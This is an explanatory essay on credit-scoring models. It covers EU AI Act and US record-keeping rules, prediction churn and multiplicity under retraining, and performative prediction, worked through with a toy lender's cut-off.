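The EU's AI Act sets several record-keeping duties for high-risk systems, which include most credit-scoring systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the text as amended in July. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is the one that uses it.

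| Article | Who | What | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation available to the authorities | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |

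None of these articles expressly requires a company to keep the old model. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. A credit scoring system could therefore comply with logs that record neither the inputs nor the model version, and so don't allow a replay. Article 15(4) covers systems that keep learning after launch, but it addresses biased outputs feeding back into the system's inputs, not the storage of past versions.

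Article 18 requires documentation to be kept for ten years and made available to the authorities, but it gives the applicant no access. The ten years also start when the system is launched rather than when it is used to judge someone. Under a rule like Article 18, the duty to keep documentation for SCHUFA's 2016 scores would have ended in 2026, while companies were still using those scores.

Six months is short compared with how long real disputes take. Suppose a lender refuses someone on 1 January, and she asks for an explanation on 1 March. In a complicated case the lender may take until 1 June to answer. She then has one month to understand the answer and object before the lender may delete the logs. OQ waited more than five years for the Court of Justice to rule. The Austrian with the mail-order company first wrote to the bureau two years after the enquiry, when a six-month log would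 have been gone for a year and a half.

Six months is only the minimum. The logs must be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which arguably can't be shorter than the time people have to contest its decisions. Other laws can lengthen or shorten the period, and the Act mentions data protection law in particular. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so their period may be quite different.

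These duties, like the others for high-risk systems, start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. Systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

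The exemption could matter a lot for models that retrain. A lender that fits the same kind of model to new data every month will surely argue that the design hasn't changed, and the regulation doesn't settle whether it has. SCHUFA's new score also went into service before the deadline. If it is a high-risk AI system, the exemption could apply to it for years, since its predecessor lasted ten. The exemption is worded broadly enough to cover the right to an explanation in Article 86 as well.

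### American guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued new guidance to American banks on managing their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced a document from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the other two regulators, published the same guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026). The reform also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

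The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It describes an inventory of models "under development or in use" as common practice and says that adequate documentation helps, but it gives no retention period. The 2011 guidance also included recently retired models in the inventory, which are the ones a person contesting an old decision needs.

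The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. Comparing a score with a cut-off is simple arithmetic, so a bank could keep careful records of its scoring model but treat the cut-off as outside the guidance, even though the cut-off is the only part of the toy lender's rule that ever changes. The guidance also allows for a bank never receiving the code, data or method behind a model it buys.

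The regulators wrote this guidance to stop banks from losing money on bad models, so it does little for applicants. A bank may keep its old models to check whether they worked, but it can learn that from overall results, without being able to rerun the decision to refuse any one applicant.

### Keeping records and erasing data

A lender that stored every applicant's full file for ten years, in case one of them complained, would have trouble complying with the GDPR. The regulation limits how much personal data controllers may hold and for how long, and it gives people a right to erasure. Keeping full files helps an applicant contest a refusal, but it also exposes thousands of others to leaks and misuse.

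The GDPR's own exceptions resolve some of the conflict. The right to erasure doesn't apply to data that are necessary for legal claims. Under Article 18, a person can also tell a controller to keep data it would otherwise delete if she needs them for a legal claim. But she has to ask before the data are deleted, and someone who doesn't know that her file contains an error has no reason to ask. A fixed period for challenging decisions helps more. If people have two years, for example, the lender has a reason to keep the record for that long but no longer.

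*Mandato* proposes storing hashes of sensitive values instead of the values themselves, which would reduce what the lender holds. If the applicant later produces the original document, anyone can check that it matches. But a model can't use a hash as input, so the decision can be replayed only if somebody still has the original value. Hashes of simple facts are also easy to reverse unless the lender mixes in a secret random number. If a feature is the number of loans a person has, an attacker can hash every number from 0 to 20 and see which one matches.

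*aiAuthZ* instead encrypts the personal contents of each entry and wipes them at the end of the retention period, but keeps the hashes. The log still passes its check because the hashes don't depend on the encrypted contents. After the wipe, a record with full inputs drops to little more than level 1. *aiAuthZ* concludes that erasure and an unbroken audit history can coexist, but the log still shows that a decision was made and what it was. That information is still personal data if the lender can connect it to a person.

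Keeping old models can expose data that people have asked to have erased. Suppose someone asks a lender to erase her data, and the lender removes her influence from its current model but keeps the old version in case a decision is contested. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) describes a way to remove her influence exactly for certain models, but notes that this doesn't protect her from someone who has the versions from before and after. The difference between their weights points to the data the lender removed.

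The danger is probably small if a year of other changes separates the two versions, and greatest in online learning, where two successive states may differ by a single person's data. The lender can limit it by letting reviewers run an old version but not copy its weights.

With online learning, the reviewer also needs the data of people who came earlier that day to recover the version of the model used for case 6,200. If one of them has had her data erased, the reviewer can't reproduce the original updates. Abdullah X's system can replay the training with an empty placeholder in place of the erased data, but this produces the model the lender would have had without that person, which was never used to judge anyone. The placeholder may also carry an identifier that reveals who she was.

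The lender could recover the versions needed for open disputes and save them in full before it erases anything. At 50 megabytes each, a thousand versions would take only 50 gigabytes. This doesn't help someone who complains after the erasure, but hourly checkpoints would at least limit the damage to the rest of the hour.

### What organisations actually keep

Most evidence about record-keeping in practice comes from studies of software developers. *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of machine-learning teams, found that keeping versions of data, models and code was the third most widely adopted practice it asked about. But *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (2020), a small study of financial technology, found that practitioners still recorded their experiments by hand in spreadsheets, although automatic tools existed.

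Later studies looked at logging statements, the lines of code that make a program record information. *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (2023) found most of them in the code for training models and the fewest in the code for deployment, the stage at which a model judges people. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) found that only 15 statements, or 4.4 per cent, recorded a model's weights. Many others recorded no measure of the model and were there to help find bugs. Of the twelve practitioners who answered a question about responsible AI, one wanted to capture "only system related events and data flow", to fix performance problems and check for data leaks.

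The 4.4 per cent figure probably overstates the problem, because developers usually save weights as separate files. The finding about deployment is more worrying, since a saved model can't reproduce a decision without the inputs of the person it judged. Banks may well do better than the average software project, and platforms that retrain quickly may do worse, but none of these studies tested either possibility. A regulator could find out by picking a few refusals from the previous year and asking the lender to run them again.

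## When retraining on similar data flips a person's result

If a lender ran last year's refused applications through its current model, some would probably be approved. A better economy or a lower cut-off could explain that, but retraining the model can also flip a result when neither the world nor the lender's policy has changed.

The toy lender never retrains, but suppose it starts doing so every month and keeps its cut-off at 575. The refused applicant's corrected score was 580 in month three, but in month four the same file scores 571. She would like to know whether the lender has learned something about borrowers like her or whether her score changed only by chance.

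### Measuring the disagreement

Churn is the share of people whose result differs between two versions of a model that judge the same people on the same data. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues introduced the measure in *Launch and Iterate* (2016). They worried that needless changes confuse users and make it hard to tell whether a new version is better.

For yes-or-no decisions, churn can't exceed the sum of the two versions' error rates, as Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, prove. When two versions disagree about someone, exactly one of them is wrong, so every disagreement uses up one error. Take 1,000 applicants and two versions that are each right about 900 of them:

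| How the errors overlap | Results that flip | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions are wrong about the same 100 people | 0 | 0% |
| The errors are unrelated, so about 10 people are in both groups | 180 | 18% |
| The versions are wrong about different people | 200 | 20% |

Accuracy is 90 per cent in every row, and a lender that watched only this figure would notice nothing.

Churn compares two existing versions of a model, while predictive multiplicity concerns all the models that the lender could have deployed with equal justification. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from the most accurate model of a given type, h₀, and call a model "competing" if its error rate exceeds that of h₀ by at most a small tolerance, ε. They define two measures, discrepancy and ambiguity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity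 to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, add a measure for one person and a stricter version of ambiguity.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Churn | Share of people for whom A(x) ≠ B(x), where A and B are two versions |
| Discrepancy | The largest churn between h₀ and any single competing model |
| Ambiguity | Share of people for whom at least one competing model disagrees with h₀ |
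| Conflict ratio | For one person, the smaller of the share of models that give a yes and the share that give a no (0 to 0.5) |
| δ-ambiguity | Share of people whose conflict ratio is above δ |

Discrepancy is at most twice the error rate of h₀, plus ε, for the same reason that churn is limited. Ambiguity can be far higher. Suppose a lender has ten equally good models, each wrong about a different tenth of its applicants. Any two models disagree about 20 per cent of people, so discrepancy is 20 per cent. But each applicant gets the wrong result from exactly one of the ten, so ambiguity is 100 per cent. The conflict ratio is still only 0.1 for everybody, because nine of the ten models agree about each person.

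### How many results depend on the choice of model

Marx and colleagues made the first exact measurements, on eight datasets about reoffending and missed court dates in the United States. One dataset covers 5,380 people scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The best linear model misclassified a third of them. Among competing models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, a single model could reverse 17 per cent of the results, and 44 per cent of people had a result that at least one model would reverse. This second share, called ambiguity, ranged from 4 to 53 per cent across the eight datasets. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, it was 72.9 per cent for African-Americans and 37.2 per cent for white people.

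These figures are worst cases, because for each person Marx and colleagues searched for the most accurate model that would reverse that person's result. When they instead trained 1,100 models in an ordinary way, varying only two settings, discrepancy on the first COMPAS dataset fell from 17 to 7 per cent and ambiguity from 44 to 10 per cent.

Ordinary training can reveal much more disagreement if the training data also vary. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 500 small decision trees on COMPAS data, varying both the settings and the sample, and found an ambiguity of 48 per cent. An exhaustive search through more than two million trees gave 52 per cent.

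The most realistic measurement comes from prisons in Catalonia, where a tool called RisCanvi has estimated the risk of reoffending since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built replacements for it using data on about 17,500 releases. They ended up with 78 simple points-based models of similar accuracy and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed on 91 per cent of these people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent.

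That is far from the worst case. By their formula, if 78 models each misjudge a third of people, the average pair could disagree about as many as 45 per cent of people. The real models weighted the same features quite differently but mostly made the same mistakes, and they disagreed mainly about people near the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest it helped that they required every model to treat demographic groups similarly and never to raise a prisoner's score for making progress.

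Still, about 30 per cent of the people in the test got a favourable result from at least one model and an unfavourable result from at least one other. A flipped score may not change the final decision, because prison staff and judges consider RisCanvi alongside other evidence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on multiplicity generally doesn't test whether disagreements between models affect the decisions people make.

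### Random seeds, new samples and real change

A retrained model may differ from the old one because of the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. It may also differ because the training sample is slightly different, even though it was drawn from the same population, or because borrowers now behave differently.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared the effect of changing the random seed with the effect of changing the training sample. They used ordinary neural networks on census income data (Adult), a credit dataset and American mortgage records (HMDA). They trained models on the same data with new seeds, and they compared a model trained on all the data with one trained on 95 per cent of it and another trained on half.

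| Dataset | New seeds, same data (ambiguity) | 5% of the data changed (churn) | Half the data changed (churn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.7% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| HMDA | 2.1% | 0.7% | 4.2% |

The seed column counts everyone whose result differed between any of several models, while the other columns compare only two, so the table doesn't prove that seeds matter more than a small change of data. But changing the seed is an easy way to find out who is at risk. People whose results changed under new seeds made up 73 to 85 per cent of those whose results flipped after the small change of data, and 47 to 68 per cent after the large one. The type of model also matters. With networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty, new seeds gave an ambiguity of 10 to 14 per cent.

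Small datasets can produce much higher churn. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) studied predictions about molecules rather than people, using nine datasets with 304 to 4,658 training examples. They retrained each model on bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random from the original data with repeats allowed, so each sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the examples. Accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points between two retrainings, but 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of the results flipped. A lender that adds one month of data to millions of records should see much less churn than this, but one with a few hundred past customers might not.

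Frohnapfel and colleagues also found that the sample matters. In census data on whether people have a job, they found fewer conflicts among models trained on one fixed sample, with different seeds and settings, than among models trained on resampled data. However, they counted a model as comparable if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's accuracy of 77.6 per cent. A lender could fairly say that a model with 68 per cent accuracy is worse, not comparable.

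In all these experiments on seeds and samples, the old and new data came from the same population, so every flip was noise. In real updates, the new data also reflects whatever has happened since the last training, including people's reactions to the model.

The toy applicant would need the lender's help to find out which cause applies to her. The lender would go back to its month-three data and train, say, 100 models on resampled versions of it. If 45 of them score her below 575, her fall from 580 to 571 is the kind of change that happens at every retraining. If all 100 score her above 575, something in the new data has probably changed her result, and the lender can look for the cause, which could be a recession or a batch of badly entered records. This test requires the fourth level of record.

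### The argument from arbitrariness

Suppose 45 of the 100 models would have refused her, even with the correct file. Some researchers think that an applicant whom the lender refused with one of those 45 would have a ground for contest. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The lender could have deployed any of these models, and its evidence doesn't favour the one it chose.
2. The models disagree about this applicant.
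3. So the lender's evidence doesn't explain why it refused her instead of accepting her. That depended on something like a random seed.
4. A refusal that seriously affects someone needs a reason that has to do with her.
5. So the refusal was arbitrary, and she should be able to contest it.

Marx and colleagues argue that people whose results depend on the choice of model should be able to contest those results and have a say in which model is used. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies this idea to refused loans.

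The claim that a refusal needs a reason about the person is the easiest to doubt, because many people consider a lottery for school places fair even though it gives no such reasons. But a school that holds a lottery tells parents so. The lender tells the applicant that it refused her because of her debts, even though it would have approved her with the same debts if the model had been trained with a different random seed.

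Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that the lender had no good reason to refuse her, not that she would have repaid. It is therefore a better argument for reviewing her application with evidence the model didn't use than for approving it automatically.

One of several answers a lender can give is that any cut-off leaves some people just below it, and small changes in the model will push some of them across. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish this situation from one in which the models' estimates are widely spread. Suppose the lender requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment. If all its models put an applicant between 89 and 91 per cent, the estimates are close and she is a marginal case. If they range from 60 to 99 per cent, the lender knows hardly anything about her prospects, and a refusal that calls them poor is misleading.

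The lender's answer is therefore good for marginal applicants but poor for the others. Even in marginal cases it has a weakness, because a lender that sets its cut-off where a loan just breaks even loses almost nothing by approving someone at the cut-off. But promising to approve everyone near the cut-off would only create a lower one, with unlucky applicants just beneath it.

The lender might also argue that the newer version was trained on more data, so the older result was the mistake. Hatherley warns that the latest version isn't guaranteed to be right, and arithmetic shows how often it is right when a result flips. Every flip is either a correction or a new mistake, and the gain in accuracy is the rate of corrections minus the rate of new mistakes. So the share of flips in which the newer version is right equals one half, plus the gain in accuracy divided by twice the churn.

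Cormier and colleagues give the example of two versions that are 90 and 91 per cent accurate. If churn is at its minimum, 1 per cent, every flip is a correction. If it is at its maximum, 19 per cent, there are ten corrections for every nine new mistakes, so the newer version is right about 53 per cent of the people whose results flip. When a version gains five points of accuracy with a churn of 6 per cent, it is right in 92 per cent of flips. The lender's answer is therefore much stronger in this case than in the example with 19 per cent churn.

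But the formula averages over flips in both directions. A retrained model that improved mainly by identifying more future defaulters may be right about most of its new refusals but wrong about most of its new approvals.

I expect lenders to object most often that anyone can find some model that favours them. There is a lot of truth in this. In their exhaustive search, Marx and colleagues deliberately built a model around each person in turn, and a lawyer with a computer could do the same for a client.

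Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the competing models must be drawn at random from those the lender's own method would produce, without regard to the person's features. The test is then how many of these models accept her. Singh and Castillo similarly distinguish what their training procedure tends to produce, which their 91 per cent figure describes, from whether some acceptable model exists that would flip a given person's result.

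Even with random selection, people can still disagree about how accurate a model must be to enter the pool. If the lender tests on 1,000 people, a tolerance of ten points is not defensible, but one point seems to be, because chance alone can easily move a measured accuracy of 90 per cent by that much.

### Ways to reduce flips

The most direct method is to train the new model to agree with the old one, which Cormier and colleagues do by changing the training labels. Suppose a borrower repaid, which is labelled 1, and the old model gave her a score of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The old model was correct because her score was above zero, so the new model is trained toward a mixture of the label and the score, such as 0.6. Where the old model was wrong, the new one is trained toward a weakened form of the true label. Giving the old scores more weight makes fewer results flip, but it also makes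 the new model respond less to useful changes.

In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) train the new model to imitate the old model's outputs. They show that this is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn, so a lender could in principle decide how many flips it will tolerate and train accordingly.

These methods were made for companies that want smooth product updates, and they could hurt someone with a valid complaint. If the old model wrongly refused an applicant, a new one that imitates it is more likely to refuse her again, and the lender can point out that both versions gave the same result. They also make the model slower to adapt when the world has changed.

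Averaging several models can reduce churn without tying the new model to the old one. In the chemistry experiments, Prastalo and Jablonka trained five models on different bootstrap samples and averaged their outputs. This cut churn by 40 to 54 per cent on every dataset without lowering accuracy, but took five times as much computing. Averaging five models trained on the same sample with different seeds didn't reliably help, which suggests that most of the instability came from the sample. Training two models together, with a penalty for differences between their predictions, gave a median of 45 per cent less churn than averaging two trained separately. These percentages may not carry over to loans.

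An average is also harder to explain, and a reviewer needs all five models to reproduce a decision. Lenders with points-based scores avoid most of these problems because the average of five points tables is itself a points table.

A lender can also abstain, sending unstable cases to a person instead of deciding automatically. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that if the lender abstains whenever any competing model disagrees, the share of cases it sends is the ambiguity. An ambiguity of 44 per cent, as found in the COMPAS data, would take a great deal of staff time. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight only for people with high conflict ratios. One extra retraining may be enough to find many of them. When Prastalo and Jablonka ranked molecules by how unstable they looked after a single retraining, the top 30 per cent included 58 to 100 per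 cent of the flips.

Frohnapfel and colleagues also argue that the EU's AI Act points towards such individual checks, because it requires providers to document accuracy for "specific persons". But the phrase continues "or groups of persons", so a provider could probably comply by documenting accuracy only for groups.

Singh and Castillo propose giving the person the benefit of the doubt by using the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. Compared with their basic single models, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked as likely to reoffend from 43 to 28 per cent and raised overall accuracy from about 65 to 71 per cent. However, it also raised the share of reoffenders the system missed from 17 to 31 per cent. The RisCanvi model now in use misses 84 per cent of reoffenders.

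A lender shouldn't expect the same gain. Most released prisoners in the test didn't reoffend, but the training data contained too many reoffenders because, for recent years, it was too early to know who would stay out of prison. The single models therefore overestimated risk, and favouring low-risk predictions helped. The rule also becomes more lenient with each added model, since one favourable prediction is enough. The equivalent for loans would be to approve anyone accepted by at least one model, and the lender would pay for the extra defaults.

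Finally, an organisation can retrain less often. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) suggests retraining only when the probability that the world has changed exceeds the cost of an unnecessary update divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. If an unnecessary update costs 20,000 euros and an outdated model costs 100,000, the lender would retrain only when the probability of a change is above 20 per cent. The costs of an update include computing, deployment risks and possible drops in performance, but not the harm to an applicant who loses a loan because her score fell from 580 to 571 for no reason. If the lender had to count that harm, it would retrain less often.

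## When decisions change the data: performative prediction

A lender that retrains its model is learning partly from the effects of its own earlier decisions. Applicants adapt to the rule, for instance by paying off a credit card to raise their score. People the lender refuses never get the chance to repay, so it never records the outcome that would show a refusal was wrong. Researchers call this missing data the problem of selective labels, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

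A decision can also change the outcome directly. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it predicts she is likely to default. The higher payments then make her more likely to default. The paper calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

### Why the toy lender's cut-off moves

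The hypothetical lender's cut-offs of 500, 550, 575, 587.5 and 593.75 come from applicants adapting. Its policy is to lend to people who are at least average, so each month it sets the cut-off at the mean score of the previous month's applicants. Those applicants knew the cut-off they faced. Some raised their scores to reach it, and others who were far below it didn't apply. Suppose that, as a result, their mean score is always 300 plus half the cut-off. Then:

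next cut-off = 300 + 0.5 × current cut-off

A cut-off of 500 leads to 300 + 250 = 550 the next month, then 300 + 275 = 575. A cut-off of 600 would stay the same, because 300 + 300 = 600. The lender starts 100 points below 600, and the gap halves every month, to 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the cut-off approaches 600.

If applicants responded more strongly, with 1.2 in place of one half, the cut-off would go from 500 to 900, 1,380 and then 1,956, each rise 1.2 times the last. On a real scale it would soon reach the top, and the lender would refuse nearly everybody.

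Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies retraining of exactly this form, in which the new model equals a stable part plus a multiple of the old model. The toy lender's stable part is 300 and its multiple is 0.5. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to find both numbers. The cut-off rose by 50 points and then by 25, so the multiple is 25/50 = 0.5. The stable part is 575 − 0.5 × 550 = 300, and the cut-off must be heading for 300/(1 − 0.5) = 600. The toy applicant could have worked out in month three that her corrected score of 580 would soon be too low. (This works only if nothing else is changing. A recession in month two would spoil the calculation.)

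Hardt also shows how to stop predictions from growing without limit as a model retrains. The lender can add a penalty that pulls each new model towards zero, which here means dividing the result by 1 + δ. With a response of 1.2 and δ = 0.5, each new cut-off is 200 + 0.8 times the current one, and the cut-off settles at 1,000. But applicants facing that cut-off would have a mean score of 1,500, so the lender would no longer be setting its cut-off at the average. In Hardt's main example, a video platform predicting how long people will watch, the shrunken predictions still rank videos by quality, which may be all the platform needs, but a lender needs the cut-off itself to be right.

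### The framework

Perdomo and colleagues' framework covers models with any number of weights, denoted θ. The loss ℓ measures how badly a model fits one person's record. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed population and looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. In performative prediction, the population depends on which model is used.

The toy lender fits the framework if its "model" is just the cut-off c and its loss is the squared distance between c and an applicant's score. The mean of a set of scores has the smallest average squared distance from them, so setting the cut-off at the mean is a form of retraining. In the last column, I assume the spread of scores stays the same.

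| Term | Definition | For the toy lender |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution map, D(θ) | The data the population produces once θ is in use | Scores with a mean of 300 + 0.5c |
| Performative risk, PR(θ) | The average loss of θ on D(θ), the data it produces itself | The average squared distance between c and the scores of people who faced c |
| Repeated retraining | The next model is the one with the lowest average loss on D(current θ) | Next c = 300 + 0.5c |
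| Performatively stable | No model has a lower average loss on D(θ) than θ itself | c = 600 |
| Performatively optimal | No model has a lower performative risk than θ | c = 600 |
| ε-sensitive | The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′ | ε = 0.5 |

The distance between two populations is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average change to people's data that would turn one population into the other. If the lender raises its cut-off by 10 points and every applicant's score rises by 5, the distance between the old and new populations is 5.

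The stable and optimal models coincide for the toy lender, but they usually differ. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, half of the people have a feature x = 1 and half have x = −1, and the model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θx for a good outcome. The true probability is 0.5 + μx + εθx, so the predictions are partly self-fulfilling. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

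When μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model predicts that 75 per cent of people with x = 1 will do well, and 75 per cent do. The optimal model predicts 83 per cent, but only 77 per cent do well. Its predictions are exaggerated, but the exaggeration makes people's outcomes more predictable, which lowers the average loss. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this "steering", as opposed to learning.

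It's much easier to check whether a model is stable than whether it is optimal. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), to check stability an organisation only has to retrain on the data its model produced and see whether it gets the same model back. To show that the model is optimal, it would have to know how every alternative model would perform on the data that alternative would produce. This is one reason so much of the research is about stability.

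### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem uses ε and two properties of the loss to give conditions under which repeated retraining converges. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes a little. The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

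The proof compares the distance between two models before and after one round of retraining. If the models differ by 1, the populations they produce differ by at most ε. The slopes of the average loss on those two populations then differ by at most εβ. Since the loss curves by at least γ, a difference of εβ in slope can move the minimum, and so the retrained model, by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together, so repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

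For the toy lender's squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so the factor equals ε. This is why the gap to 600 halves every month.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing:

- **Low sensitivity.** With ε = 1.2, the toy lender's cut-off runs away.
- **Smoothness.** Without it, a tiny change in the data can move the best model a long way, so even a weak response from the population can keep the model moving.
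- **Strong convexity.** Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the population responds with y = εθ. If θ is slightly positive, so is y, and the best new model is −1. That makes y negative, so the next model is 1, and the sequence alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

Perdomo and colleagues tested this with a simulated lender and real credit records. Applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer, without becoming more likely to repay. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded very strongly.

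Real lenders also train on a limited number of people. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining gets close to the stable model if each sample is large enough, but random differences between samples still shift the retrained model. The chance flips that Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured would therefore continue even after a lender's model had settled near the stable one.

Later criticism has mainly targeted the sensitivity condition. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls such restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", because organisations often use a cut-off score to make decisions. A small change in someone's score can then completely change what happens to her.

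Another example from Perdomo and colleagues, pictured here in a school, shows how retraining can fail to reach a stable model. The school predicts the chance that its pupils will graduate, and helps them if the prediction is 50 per cent or less. Suppose that with help they all graduate and without it none do. If the model predicts 0 per cent, the school helps the pupils and they graduate. The retrained model then predicts 100 per cent, so the school stops helping and the next year's pupils do not graduate. After further retraining, the model predicts 0 per cent again. No single prediction can come true, so no stable model exists.

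I think cut-offs are less of a problem for a large lender than this suggests. If applicants' scores are spread smoothly, moving the cut-off by one point changes the decision for only a few of them, and the data as a whole may change gradually. But in a points-based system, thousands of people can have the same total, and the lender can then refuse all of them by moving the cut-off one point.

### Slow populations, several lenders and constant updates

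The basic framework assumes that people respond to a new model immediately and completely, but paying off debts takes longer than a month. Suppose the toy lender's applicants make only half of their adjustment each month, and that their mean score was 500 before the lender started. The cut-offs are then 500, 525, 543.75 and 557.8, so they still approach 600, but at half the speed. The toy applicant would have got her loan in month three, even with the wrong debt on her file. With a response of 1.2, the cut-offs still diverge, but more slowly. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, researchers have proved that retraining converges when populations adapt slowly, under a generalised version of the sensitivity condition.

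Outside conditions may also never stop changing. Hardt finds that if they change in a repeating cycle, as with Christmas spending, retraining can settle into a matching cycle of models instead of a single model. Two versions from different seasons would then differ every year, even though nothing was wrong with the retraining.

With several lenders, each one's decisions affect the others' data. Suppose a lender's applicants raise their scores by 0.6 points for each point it adds to its cut-off, and by another 0.6 for each point its rival adds. If only one lender retrained, its cut-off would settle at a stable value. If both retrain, the responses add up to 1.2 and both cut-offs move by ever larger amounts. A lender that tested its own retraining in isolation would find nothing wrong. Researchers have also proved convergence for several decision makers, under conditions that account for everyone's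 influence. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that with a single decision maker these conditions reduce to Perdomo and colleagues' original condition.

In online learning, it is important to distinguish between updating a model and deploying it because, as Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, people respond only to deployed models. The paper calls it greedy deployment when a lender puts every update into use at once, and lazy deployment when the lender collects many updates privately before releasing a new version. Both reach the stable model under the conditions of the original theorem. Greedy deployment works well if people respond weakly, while lazy deployment converges faster if they respond strongly. Lazy deployment needs more data but creates fewer versions,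 so the lender has less to store in case someone contests a decision.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that an organisation can do without the sensitivity condition if it picks at random from a collection of models instead of using just one. The collection is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data that the collection produced. Many ordinary online learning methods provably produce such a collection, however the population responds. The result extends to several decision makers and to populations that react to the whole history of models. By contrast, if people respond strongly, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

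Suppose the school trains on the results of all past years, not just the latest. Starting from 0, its predictions are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, getting closer to one half. But the school helps its pupils when the prediction is exactly one half and doesn't when it is slightly higher, so the decision flips every year. A guarantee that predictions will stabilise therefore doesn't guarantee that decisions will.

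The method in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* needs far fewer deployments than earlier methods. The count grows roughly with the number of weights times the logarithm of the precision required, and Farina and Perdomo prove that in the worst case, at high precision, hardly any improvement is possible. For 50 weights and an error of 0.01, the method needs about 230 deployments, leaving out constants that the theory doesn't specify. A lender that released one version a month would need about 19 years. Real populations are presumably easier than the worst case, but the lender's customers, the law and the economy will all have changed long before then.

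### The people whose outcomes nobody sees

These results all assume that the organisation sees the outcomes of everyone it judges, which a lender never does. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal study of selective labels in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Doctors have known about a version of the problem for much longer, because they often give a definitive test only to patients who already look ill.

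The gap in the data can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records of applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub refused 337,277 of them and issued 53,367 loans whose results are known, of which 8,644 defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted. If they had all repaid, the default rate among all 390,644 applicants would have been 2 per cent, and if they had all defaulted, it would have been 89 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires assumptions that the lender's own records cannot confirm.

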